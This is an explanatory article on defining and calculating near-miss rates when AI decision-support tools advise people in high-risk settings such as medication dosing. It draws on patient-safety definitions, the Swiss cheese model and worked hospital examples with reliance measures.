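# Near-miss rates in high-risk human-AI decisions

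## Near misses, overrides and why safety work counts them

A near miss is an error that could have harmed someone but did not. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear power plants record near misses, hoping to find weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Near misses now also occur in some high-risk decisions where an artificial intelligence (AI) program makes a recommendation and a person decides, because the person sometimes catches the program's mistake. The near-miss rate is the share of the program's high-risk recommendations that are wrong and that the person catches.

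Suppose a doctor wants to start a hospital patient on morphine tablets. A dosing tool uses the patient's age, weight and kidney function to propose 50 mg, but the right dose is 5 mg. The pharmacist who checks the order knows that 50 mg is dangerous for someone who has never taken opioids, goes back to the chart, and corrects the dose. The patient gets 5 mg and is unharmed. Unless the pharmacist writes a report or the software stores both the proposed and final doses, the hospital has no record that its tool can be wrong by a factor of ten, or that a person caught the error this time.

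### Whether the event reached the patient

In medicine, the World Health Organization (WHO) divides patient safety incidents into three types. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) illustrates them with a blood transfusion. If staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss, which WHO defines as an incident that did not reach the patient. If the patient receives the blood and it turns out to be compatible, that is a no-harm incident, which reached the patient but resulted in no discernible harm. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies of the reaction, that is a harmful incident.

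Of the three outcomes, only the death involves harm. A near miss differs from a no-harm incident in whether the event reached the patient. In the morphine case, the pharmacist corrected the dose before the patient received it, so the event was a near miss. If a nurse had given the 50 mg and the patient had only slept heavily, it would have been a no-harm incident, and the hospital would quite possibly not have known that anything had gone wrong.

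The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which publishes data from hospital event reports, makes the same distinction in slightly different words. Its *Dashboard Information* defines an "incident" as an event that reached a patient, with or without harm, and a "near miss" as one that did not. AHRQ also uses the category "unsafe condition" for a hazard that does not yet involve any identifiable patient, such as an out-of-date medicine on a shelf. A dosing tool with a misplaced decimal point in its tables would presumably be an unsafe condition until it produced a dose for a particular person.

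The distinction is not always clear, because people can disagree about what "reached" means. AHRQ includes any action that exposes a patient to harm, so if a nurse hands a patient the wrong pill and the patient recognises it and refuses, AHRQ calls that an incident. On the same reading, WHO's example of a near miss, in which the wrong blood was already connected to the patient's line, would arguably be an incident too. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on PSNet, a patient safety website that AHRQ funds, classifies an almost identical pill case as a near miss, because PSNet defines a near miss as any error that caused no injury, whether early detection or luck prevented it. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), an American report on standards for safety data, also counts errors that did no harm because of chance, prevention or mitigation as near misses.

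Definitions of safety terms have long varied widely. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), which set out the definitions behind WHO's categories, cites one survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". For *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) asked health professionals, regulators and people from other high-risk industries what a near miss is, and found no clear agreement. A hospital can therefore raise or lower its near-miss count by changing a definition, without any change in what happens to its patients.

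The narrower definition is better for judging how well people catch errors, because the wider one also counts errors that nobody caught. If a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose, the hospital can study and teach what the pharmacist did, and perhaps make it more likely to happen again. The wider definition treats this the same as a patient swallowing the overdose and happening to tolerate it, even though every check between the tool and the patient has then failed. Runciman and colleagues distinguish the two events by naming the parts of a rescue: "detection" is whatever leads to the discovery of an incident, a "mitigating factor" is whatever stops or slows its progress towards harm, and the two together make up "recovery". They argue that information on how people make these "saves" can improve system design and training. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in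 Health Care*, proposes that hospitals record whether each event reached the patient and what detected it: a person, an alarm, the patient or chance. The definition for AI advice, which the next section sets out exactly, likewise depends on whether a person overrode a wrong recommendation.

### Barriers with holes in them

The popular form of the idea that errors pass through a series of checks, any of which may stop them, comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, contrasts two approaches to mistakes. The "person approach" is to find the individual who slipped and blame or retrain them. The "system approach" is to assume that people will make errors and ask why the defences failed to stop this one. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are procedures, or people such as surgeons, pilots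 and control room operators.

Reason compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. Some holes come from "active failures", which are slips and rule violations by people working directly with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Others come from "latent conditions" that designers and managers create, often long before an accident, such as understaffing, an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Latent conditions matter especially here because an organisation can find and repair them before an accident happens.

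*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the origin of the Swiss cheese model. Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The planes came from the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards one behind another. Rob Lee suggested the cheese in the early 1990s. Critics have since called the model simplistic and too general to explain particular accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze think it remains relevant because it directs attention to the organisation behind an error and because high-risk industries have kept using it. Both views can be right. The model is good at showing why an error caught at the third check is still worth investigating, but it supplies no numbers. It also doesn't settle whether the holes in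 one slice are related to the holes in the next, which matters a great deal when one of the slices is a person reading a computer's advice.

### Why safety work counts precursors

A hypothetical hospital puts 10,000 orders a month through its dosing tool, which gets 100 of them wrong. Pharmacists stop 90 of these, and nurses at the bedside stop nine of the remaining ten. One wrong dose a month reaches a patient. If one such dose in twenty does serious harm, the hospital has a serious accident about once every twenty months. Over the same period, its staff intercept nearly 2,000 wrong doses. A safety team that studied only accidents, and not these near misses, would have a single case to work from and might wait years to learn whether a repair had worked.

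An organisation that is already fairly safe has few accidents to learn from. Reason argues that without detailed analysis of mishaps, near misses and what he calls "free lessons", people cannot find the traps that keep producing the same error, or know where the limit of safe operation is until they cross it. He also describes reliability as a "dynamic non-event". Staff keep the system safe by constant small adjustments, and because nothing goes wrong, nobody looks at how they did it. Overriding a wrong dose is one of those adjustments, so counting overrides makes a little of that work visible.

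The argument assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* (Wangler, Fujikawa and colleagues, 2011) quotes WHO's earlier draft guidelines, which describe the common causes as "assumed (though not proven)". The barrier model makes the assumption plausible, since a caught overdose and a fatal one follow the same path until somebody notices the first. But the errors that people notice may differ from those they miss. A morphine dose of 50 mg in place of 5 stands out to any pharmacist, but one of 8 mg may not. Near-miss records could therefore fill up with conspicuous mistakes and leave out the subtle ones that reach patients.

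### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation shows what it takes to get people to share such information. In 1974 TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline had already warned its own pilots, but no other airline's, about a similar near miss. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else may report an actual or potential safety problem to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA employs active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, to run this Aviation Safety Reporting System. They remove whatever could identify the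 people involved and return the strip bearing the reporter's name as a receipt. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The receipt can also protect the reporter from a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA will impose no fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the person has had no finding against them in the previous five years, and they filed the report within ten days.

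Charles Billings, who started the system, said in a 1998 interview that WHO quotes at length that pilots report because they are sincerely interested in safety and believe the system uses the information to improve it, rather than only counting failures. He did not think they reported out of fear for their own lives. His remark is a reason for caution in calculating a rate from the reports. Between 1988 and 1994 the system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their altitude, so at least that many overshoots occurred. Because people choose whether to report, the reports alone can't show how many more there were or whether flying was becoming safer.

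### When the error comes from a program

AI decision support is software that uses the facts of a case to produce a recommendation, score or warning, and leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include the dosing tool and programs that mark suspicious areas on scans for radiologists. In principle, such software can solve part of aviation's problem by logging every recommendation and every final decision, so nobody has to volunteer a report. The pharmacist or radiologist also becomes a barrier in Reason's sense, because their job includes stopping the program's errors.

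A pharmacist checking an AI tool's dose recommendations can make two opposite errors, and either can harm the patient. The pharmacist may accept a recommendation of 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg. Or the tool may correctly recommend a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, and the pharmacist may restore the usual dose out of habit or because the tool has already issued forty needless warnings that day. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. If a hospital urges pharmacists to challenge the tool more often, they will probably stop more wrong doses but also change more correct ones. In a log that records only overrides, correct and mistaken overrides look the same until somebody establishes which dose was right.

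Accepting wrong advice is the better-known danger, and much of the concern about it is about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss what the automation did not flag. In the first form, the pharmacist accepts the tool's proposed dose of 50 mg even though the patient's weight and history on the screen do not fit it. In the second, the tool does not flag a dangerous combination of drugs, and the pharmacist, who would once have checked for it, assumes the combination is safe. Even diligent, capable people can show this bias, because trusting a tool that is right 99 times in 100 is sensible nearly every time. The habit makes their work quick and mostly correct, but it also leads them to miss the one error.

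Automation bias also undermines calculations that treat successive checks as independent. In the invented hospital, the nurses caught nine in ten of the wrong doses that got past the pharmacists. Suppose they come to assume that a dose approved by both the tool and a pharmacist must be right, and now catch only five in ten. Five wrong doses a month would then reach patients instead of one. Near misses would fall only from 99 to 95, so a manager watching that figure alone would see a slight improvement, if anything, even though the danger to patients had grown fivefold.

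A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) points out that some hospitals celebrate more event reports as proof of an open culture, while others celebrate fewer as proof of fewer errors. Automatic logging removes the ambiguity that comes from people's willingness to report, but the number of AI errors that staff caught still doesn't show how many they missed. Ninety overrides of wrong doses in a month might mean either that the tool was wrong 100 times and the pharmacists missed ten errors, or that it was wrong 900 times and they missed 810.

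## What counts as a near miss when an AI advises a person

To count near misses in its dosing tool's log, a hospital needs a rule for which entries qualify. When an AI gives advice, a near miss must meet four conditions: the decision is high-risk, the recommendation is wrong, a person overrides it, and the final decision is right, so no harm follows. Some definitions add a fifth, that the person only narrowly avoided the error. The pharmacist who changed 50 mg of morphine to 5 mg clearly meets the first four. Many other overrides are harder to classify, and two hospitals that classify them differently will report different numbers for the same events.

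### Lee's formula

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes measures for judging whether people and AI programs are ready to make decisions together. They fall into four groups: outcomes, reliance on the AI, safety and harm, and learning over time. Lee puts near misses in the safety and harm group, describes them in the main text as high-risk disagreements narrowly avoided, and gives a formula for their rate in an appendix. It amounts to this fraction:

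$$\text{near-miss rate}=\frac{\text{number of high-risk decisions with } h_1=y \text{ and } a\neq y}{N}$$

N is the number of decisions. For each decision, y is the right answer, a is the AI's recommendation and h₁ is the person's final decision after seeing it. The top line counts the high-risk decisions in which the recommendation was wrong but the final decision was right. The formula needs no separate term for the override, because a right decision must differ from a wrong recommendation.

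Lee defines the rate in words as a proportion of high-risk cases, but N in the formula covers every decision. If a tool advises on 1,000 decisions, 200 of them high-risk, and people catch 10 wrong recommendations among those 200, the rate is 5% by the wording and 1% by the formula. The formula also doesn't account for the word "narrowly". Lee's data include each person's initial decision and the time of each step, which could show how close the error came, but the formula uses neither. It counts a pharmacist who dismisses 50 mg at a glance the same as one who signs for it before having second thoughts.

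Lee uses a looser definition when matching each measure to a source of data. There, near misses are "high-risk disagreements", which an organisation would find in its logs of disagreement between people and the AI. Disagreements are much easier to collect because nobody has to establish the right answer. But they include cases where a pharmacist overrides a correct dose, which are wrong overrides rather than near misses.

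The paper is an extended abstract that Lee presented as a poster at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. Lee calls the taxonomy a starting point and expects it to need refinement and validation in each field.

If the log also holds the person's initial decision, eight sequences of right and wrong are possible. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out all eight to compare the names that different researchers give them. In the vocabulary of near misses, they are:

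| Initial decision | AI recommendation | Final decision | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | near miss: the person kept to the right answer |
| wrong | wrong | right | near miss: the person corrected both errors |
| right | wrong | wrong | escaped error: the person gave up a right answer |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | escaped error |
| wrong | right | right | human error that the AI caught |
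| wrong | right | wrong | wrong override: the person kept to a wrong answer |
| right | right | wrong | wrong override: the person gave up a right answer |
| right | right | right | no error |

A near miss covers two different events. In the first, a pharmacist who has already decided on the correct dose of 5 mg ignores a bad suggestion from the tool. In the second, a pharmacist who would have written 30 mg sees the tool propose 50, is surprised enough to recheck the chart, and settles on 5. Casolin and colleagues note that both count as "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view of reliance on AI. Under a newer approach, which compares people's decisions with the ones they would have made unaided, the first is "correct self-reliance" and the second has no name.

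### The stage of the catch

"Narrowly" could refer to time, to how close the person came to accepting the advice, or to how much harm would have followed. Health workers can apply the term "near miss" very strictly. A nurse interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of incident reporting, described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing and putting it back. Managers apparently wanted a near-miss report for that, and the nurse said staff would "drown in paperwork". In another account, doctors write orders in the wrong patient's chart, and nurses phone them to have the orders moved. The nurses don't consider this a near miss because they had a chance to fix it. If pharmacists applied that test to a dosing tool, almost no override would count as a near miss, because every override is a chance to fix something.

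Suppose the tool recommends 50 mg of morphine when the correct dose is 5 mg, and two pharmacists stop the error at different points. The first worked out 5 mg before opening the tool and keeps to it, so the patient is never in much danger from the tool's error. The second accepts 50 mg, then cancels it ten minutes later after seeing that the patient has never taken opioids. Only that second look protected the patient, and on a busier day the pharmacist might not have taken it.

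The pharmacist may also miss the error, and a nurse may catch it and refuse to give the dose. The pharmacist's decision was wrong, but nobody carried it out, so this is still a near miss if the "final decision" is the one that staff act on. If the nurse notices only after the patient has swallowed the first of five 10 mg tablets, and the patient is fine, the event is a no-harm incident under WHO's definition because it reached the patient, even though somebody corrected the dose.

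Luck complicates all of these. CDC's *NHSN Biovigilance Component Protocol* (2011), an American system for reporting transfusion errors, divides near misses into two categories. In a "planned recovery", a standard process or barrier catches the mistake before the transfusion. In an "unplanned recovery", somebody finds it by accident or through a "lucky catch". A nurse who catches a mistaken 50 mg morphine dose by checking every opioid order against the chart makes a planned recovery. If a visiting daughter remarks that 50 mg sounds like a lot, the recovery is unplanned. The patient is equally safe in both cases, but only the nurse's check is likely to catch similar errors in future.

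A yes-or-no judgement of "narrowly" loses all this information. It would be better to record when the error was caught: before the person saw the advice, on reading it, after accepting it, at a later check, or after the action began. A separate field could record whether the catch was planned or lucky. Each organisation could then decide which catches count as near misses. *Defining near misses* (Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2010) proposes two definitions based on how people handle errors, and argues that the better one may depend on the organisation.

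Counting near misses by stage would also reveal changes that leave the total the same. In the invented hospital of 10,000 orders, pharmacists caught 90 wrong doses a month and nurses caught nine. If pharmacists caught 60 and nurses 39, the total would still be 99, but far more wrong doses would reach the bedside.

Late catches may also be harder to make. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes for errors at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The developers first considered running it when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. They moved the check earlier after finding in testing that clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and could find it uncomfortable to take it back. Here the program was correcting the person, but someone who doubts a wrong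 recommendation after acting on it presumably feels the same reluctance.

Time stamps can identify most of the stages. Knowing whether somebody had the right answer beforehand requires recording their initial decision, which takes time on every case. Hospitals could collect the rest on a form like the one that *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes for meetings that review AI errors case by case. Staff enter the program's output, the output that would have been safe, the action they took, the potential harm and how somebody detected the problem.

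### Cases that strain the definition

Changing part of an AI's recommendation can count as an override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what an air traffic controller can do with a recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, check it with others such as pilots or supervisors, temporarily disable some of the AI's functions, or escalate the problem to technical support. If a controller keeps the AI's plan for separating two aircraft but changes an unsafe altitude to a safe one, this is a near miss because the final decision differs from the recommendation and is right. If the controller calls the pilot to check, whether the case is a near miss depends on what the controller does with the answer.

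A person can reject wrong advice and still make a wrong decision. For example, a pharmacist may reject an AI's recommendation of 50 mg and write 15 mg when the right dose is 5 mg. The patient is better off, but this is still an escaped error because the final decision is wrong. Another of Lee's measures, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, would count it as a success. This problem can arise with doses and treatment plans, which can be wrong in many ways, but not when there are only two possible answers, such as operating or not operating, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

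Partial corrections happen in practice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 Penda visits in which clinicians had consulted an earlier version of AI Consult, and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians appeared to adopt that advice fully in 25 visits, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm, so a definition based only on harm would count all 115 as near misses. On the narrower definition, at most the 48 visits with no apparent adoption qualify, and only if the clinician's own plan was sound. The reviewers had safety concerns about the initial notes in 547 of the 1,469 visits.

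A correction can also fix one problem and introduce another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 patient cases in stages and had AI systems make decisions at each stage. When explicitly corrected on their first error, the systems fixed it 73.6% of the time. But after 30.2% of the corrections, they made a new, potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages. The systems were revising their own plans, so we can infer little about pharmacists from the figures. They are still a good reason to judge the whole final decision, not only the part that somebody changed.

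A person can be right to override the AI but do it for the wrong reason. For example, a pharmacist might reject a recommended dose of 50 mg after misreading the patient's age as 92 instead of 29. The recommendation was wrong and the final dose is right, so the event counts as a near miss, but it should be classed as a lucky catch. A log of doses can't reveal the misreading, though a note of the pharmacist's reason might. People who distrust the tool and reject everything will also catch every wrong recommendation, and the harm will be visible only if the correct recommendations they rejected are counted too.

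**A defensible but inferior recommendation.** Lee's formula has only two categories, right and wrong. Chen and colleagues had raters score each decision as acceptable, suboptimal but defensible, or unacceptable, and separately score its potential harm from none to severe. They separate the scores because an unjustified test may be unacceptable without doing much harm, while a defensible treatment may still carry moderate risk. A sensible rule for near misses would require both an unacceptable recommendation and at least moderate potential harm. If the tool proposes 7.5 mg and the pharmacist changes it to 5 mg, and either dose would be reasonable, the change reflects a preference. Counting it as a near miss would make the tool look more dangerous and the pharmacist more vigilant than they are.

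Whether a recommendation is unacceptable can be disputed. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study of sepsis treatment, the researchers designed some recommendations to be unsafe, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors validated them as unsafe. The researchers still acknowledge the objection that sepsis has no agreed right treatment to measure against.

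*Overview of medical errors and adverse events* distinguishes errors of commission, which are things done, from errors of omission, which are things left undone. Suppose a tool that checks orders for dangerous drug combinations misses one, and the pharmacist spots it. If the tool did check the order, its silence amounted to advice that the order was safe, and the pharmacist overrode that advice. If the tool was offline, it gave no advice, and AHRQ's "unsafe condition" fits better than "near miss". The version of AI Consult that Korom and colleagues tested makes the two cases easier to tell apart, because it displays a green tick when it finds no concern. If a tool shows nothing in either case, the hospital can't tell which one occurred unless the software logs every check.

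An unread recommendation can be miscounted as a near miss. Clinicians using AI Consult must acknowledge a red alert but can leave a yellow one unopened. If an unopened alert is wrong and the clinician's plan is right, the case satisfies Lee's formula, although nobody caught anything. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, shows how common such false catches could be. In some of the consultations, the program hid its diagnosis from the physician. The hidden diagnosis was wrong in 47 consultations, and in 28 of those the physician's first diagnosis did not match it. A log of disagreements would record 28 overrides of advice that no physician had seen. In the other 19, the physician independently made the same mistake as the program, so a shared error doesn't prove that the person followed the AI. Unread recommendations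 can stay in the log with a flag, so that analysts can exclude them when measuring how well people review advice.

### When the AI catches the person

The AI can also correct the person's error. Agweyu and colleagues found that, after consulting AI Consult, clinicians fully removed a risk in their own initial notes in 67 visits and partly removed one in 51. The researchers caution that they could not know what the clinicians already had in mind, so the program may not have caused every change. Korom and colleagues found that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the later version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

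In a simple log, a person not acting on harmful advice and a person reducing a risk after consulting the tool both look like a disagreement that ended well. A combined count would rise both when the tool improves and when it gets worse. In the Kenyan review, that count would include 48 visits of the first kind and 118 of the second.

Lee has a separate measure for the opposite event, "AI-help", but some cases count as both AI-help and a near miss. The AI-help formula requires only that the initial decision was wrong and the final one right, regardless of whether the AI's advice was right. The pharmacist who would have written 30 mg, saw the AI recommend 50 and ended at 5 therefore counts as AI-help and, since the decision is high-risk, as a near miss. Requiring a correct recommendation for AI-help would remove the overlap.

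The AI can also endorse a mistake that the person has already made. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the advice that reviewers had flagged as a major safety concern, many of the flags turned out to be judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as approving a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. If the clinician later corrects the treatment, the event meets the definition of a near miss, even though the error began with the clinician. We can know where the error began only if the initial decision was recorded.

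### Which decisions are high-risk

One way to decide whether a decision is high-risk is by the worst credible outcome of getting it wrong. As'ad similarly proposes scoring ordinary near misses from minor to catastrophic by the worst reasonable outcome if nobody had intercepted them. The outcome has to be reasonable because almost any drug could kill somebody, and As'ad notes that the scores are useful only if different raters agree. Near misses can be ranked by scoring them after the event, but calculating a rate also requires the number of high-risk recommendations in which nothing went wrong, so a hospital has to label whole classes of cases in advance, such as all opioid orders. Labelling in advance also prevents hindsight bias, since people who know that a recommendation was dangerous will be inclined to call the decision high-risk.

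The risk label does not measure how bad a particular error was. Under Lee's formula, correcting a morphine dose from 6 mg to 5 mg counts as much as correcting one from 50 mg to 5 mg. The hospital therefore needs to label the risk of the decision beforehand and score the harm of the error afterwards.

The other way to define a high-risk decision is by the legal category of the AI system. The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk largely by their intended use, including systems that triage emergency patients and systems that screen job applicants. Every recommendation from such a system would then count as high-risk, however minor the case.

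The definition of high-risk can change both the number and the rate of near misses, even for the same program, staff and patients. Suppose an emergency department's triage program makes 5,000 recommendations a month, and staff correct 150 wrong ones. If every recommendation counts as high-risk because of the program's legal category, there are 150 near misses in 5,000 recommendations, or 3%. If the hospital counts only patients for whom a wrong priority could credibly mean death or lasting injury, it might have 30 near misses in 600 recommendations, or 5%.

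The legal category is easier to apply because nobody has to rate individual decisions, and it suits a regulator comparing systems of one kind. But it can leave out dangerous advice. If a doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot for a morphine dose, the chatbot may well fall outside the category because its maker did not intend it for medical use. A tenfold error that the doctor caught would then not count, though it could have killed the patient as easily as the dosing tool's error. Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review clinicians' use of unapproved consumer AI in patient care, partly because nobody has validated or monitored it. The worst credible outcome is the better test for a hospital that wants to know how often bad advice nearly killed someone, though it takes more work.

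## Calculating the rate and judging whether it has changed

Once a hospital has decided which decisions are high-risk and which catches count, it can calculate a near-miss rate from a log with one entry for every recommendation. A log of overrides alone is not enough, because the rate needs a denominator and that log leaves out the wrong recommendations that staff accepted.

### What each entry must hold

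The near-miss formula needs the right answer, the recommendation, the final decision and a risk label. Lee's other measures also use the initial decision, timestamps and, where available, the person's stated confidence. A hospital would want a little more. For the order in which the tool proposed 50 mg of morphine and the pharmacist corrected it to 5 mg, a full entry might read:

| Field | Entry | Use |
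|---|---|---|
| Case class and risk label | opioid order, high-risk | decides whether the case counts |
| Initial decision | 5 mg | shows what the pharmacist would have done alone |
| Recommendation and program version | 50 mg, version 3.2 | shows what the tool proposed |
| Final decision | 5 mg | shows whether the pharmacist overrode the tool |
| Right answer and its source | 5 mg, expert panel | separates near misses from wrong overrides |
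| Severity if nobody had caught it | catastrophic | separates serious errors from trivial ones |
| Timestamps | shown 10:02, decided 10:04 | shows the stage and speed of the catch |
| Reason for override | patient has never taken opioids | separates skill from luck and preference |

The version number matters because a manufacturer may update the tool in the middle of a month, and a rate that combines two versions doesn't accurately describe either one. The pharmacist has to enter the reason at the time, since a month later they will probably remember only that the dose looked wrong. Lee notes that the right answer may come late or be expensive to establish, and suggests sampling cases or using proxies such as disagreements until it is known.

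Employers and hospitals in the European Union may need some of these fields anyway. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's oversight duties into questions about AI recruitment systems, including how the organisation logs and traces overrides and whether it uses human disagreements to update the system.

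A hospital that doesn't record the initial decision, which takes the most work to collect, can still calculate the near-miss rate, the catch rate, the number of wrong overrides and the total number of wrong final decisions. But it can't compare staff's decisions before and after the advice, so it can't tell how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, how often the advice led them to correct a mistake, or whether they would have done better alone. Casolin and colleagues' main objection to older measures of reliance is that these measures can't separate an effect of the advice from a decision the person would have made anyway.

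In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected an initial decision before showing the AI's advice. A busy pharmacy could collect initial decisions on a random sample of orders, but a small sample will contain few AI errors. If the tool is wrong 4% of the time, a sample of 500 orders will include only about 20. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder, so staff may behave differently on the sampled orders than on the rest.

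### One month of recommendations

A second hypothetical hospital has a less accurate tool than the first. In one month, the tool makes 10,000 high-risk dose recommendations. Each case has only one correct dose, and the tool gets 400 wrong.

| Recommendation | What the pharmacist did | Final decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | overrode it with the right dose | right | 300 |
| wrong | accepted it | wrong | 90 |
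| wrong | overrode it with another wrong dose | wrong | 10 |
| right | accepted it | right | 9,408 |
| right | overrode it with a wrong dose | wrong | 192 |

The 300 orders in the top row are the near misses, so the near-miss rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. The catch rate is 300 of the 400 wrong recommendations, or 75%. The other 100 are escaped errors, which make up 1% of all recommendations. In ten of them, the pharmacist rejected the tool's dose but still got the answer wrong.

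Pharmacists made 502 overrides: 300 near misses (about 60%), 10 failed corrections and 192 wrong overrides. If the hospital had treated every override as a near miss, it would have counted 202 mistakes as successes and reported a near-miss rate of 5% instead of 3%.

The month ended with 292 wrong final decisions, made up of 100 escaped errors and 192 wrong overrides. If the pharmacists had accepted every recommendation, there would have been 400. They caught 300 of those but introduced 192 new errors, a net reduction of 108. Reviewing the tool reduces the number of errors only while near misses outnumber wrong overrides. In this hospital, pharmacists overrode 2% of correct recommendations. At just over 3%, they would have cancelled the benefit even while catching just as many of the tool's errors. This comparison weights every error equally, so review could still be worthwhile at a higher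 rate of wrong overrides if the errors the pharmacists caught were fatal doses and the errors they introduced were harmless.

### Why the same rate can mean opposite things

The AI error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that are wrong, here 400 of 10,000, or 4%. The catch rate, c, is the share of those that end in a right final decision. Multiplying them cancels the number of wrong recommendations:

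$$e\times c=\frac{\text{wrong recommendations}}{\text{all recommendations}}\times\frac{\text{near misses}}{\text{wrong recommendations}}=\frac{\text{near misses}}{\text{all recommendations}}$$

So the near-miss rate always equals the AI error rate times the catch rate. In the example, 4% × 75% = 3%.

Now suppose the tool had made 1,000 wrong recommendations and the pharmacists had caught the same 300. The AI error rate would be 10% and the catch rate 30%, but the near-miss rate would still be 3%. 700 errors would have escaped instead of 100, and a board that saw only the near-miss rate could not tell the two months apart.

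A change in the near-miss rate is just as ambiguous, because on its own it doesn't show whether patients became safer. Suppose the rate halves from 3% to 1.5%. The manufacturer may have repaired the tool, so that e fell from 4% to 2% while pharmacists still caught three-quarters of its errors. Escaped errors would then also halve, from 100 to 50. Or the tool may be unchanged while the pharmacists have begun to trust it more, so that c fell from 75% to 37.5%. Escaped errors would then rise from 100 to 250.

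The near-miss rate is the minimum possible AI error rate, e. Since c can't exceed 100%, a tool with a 3% near-miss rate is wrong at least 3% of the time. Subtracting the near-miss rate from e gives the escaped error rate, so a hospital that can estimate e can also estimate how many errors got through. But e includes the errors nobody noticed, so estimating it in live use takes seeded errors or independent checks of accepted recommendations.

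### Reliance measures

Several measures from research on how people use AI advice overlap with the catch rate. Accept-on-wrong is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, here 90 of 400, or 22.5%. It is lower than the 25% that became escaped errors because it leaves out the ten orders in which a pharmacist replaced one wrong dose with another. A hospital that calculated its catch rate as 100% minus accept-on-wrong would get 77.5%.

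Accept-on-wrong also needs a second measure alongside it, because someone who rejects every recommendation scores a perfect 0%. Lee's "reliance slope" subtracts accept-on-wrong from the share of correct recommendations that people accept. For these pharmacists it is 98% minus 22.5%, or 75.5 percentage points. It would be zero for someone who accepts every recommendation or rejects every one.

Other measures depend on the initial decision. Suppose the hospital had recorded one for every order that month:

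| Recommendation | Initial decision | Number | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 320 | 280 | 40 |
| wrong | wrong | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| right | right | 9,100 | 9,058 | 42 |

When the pharmacist started with the right dose and the tool proposed a wrong one, the pharmacist kept the right dose in 280 of 320 orders. This share, 87.5%, is called relative self-reliance. When the pharmacist started with a wrong dose and the tool proposed the right one, the pharmacist switched to the tool's dose in 350 of 500 orders. This share, 70%, is called relative AI reliance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced both measures in 2023.

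Relative self-reliance is higher than the catch rate because it leaves out the 80 orders that both the pharmacist and the tool got wrong at first, of which pharmacists corrected only 20. The catch rate therefore depends on what staff know as well as how they treat advice. If the hospital hired better pharmacists who started with the right dose in 360 of the 400 cases but otherwise behaved the same way, they would end up right in 325 and the catch rate would rise from 75% to 81%, while relative self-reliance would stay at 87.5%.

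Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes another use for the initial decision. On the cases where the AI is wrong, Liu compares how often people were right before and after seeing its advice. The second figure is the catch rate. Here the pharmacists started with the right dose in 320 of the 400 cases and finished with it in 300, so accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. Despite the 75% catch rate, they would have caught slightly more of these errors if they had never seen the tool's doses. The tool still helped across the whole month, as 580 of their initial decisions were wrong but only 292 of their final ones. Liu reanalysed five public experiments with 1,074 participants, and in the one on art, people who resisted misleading advice better tended to do worse when the advice was correct. He therefore argues for reporting both how well people resist wrong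 advice and how well they do with correct advice.

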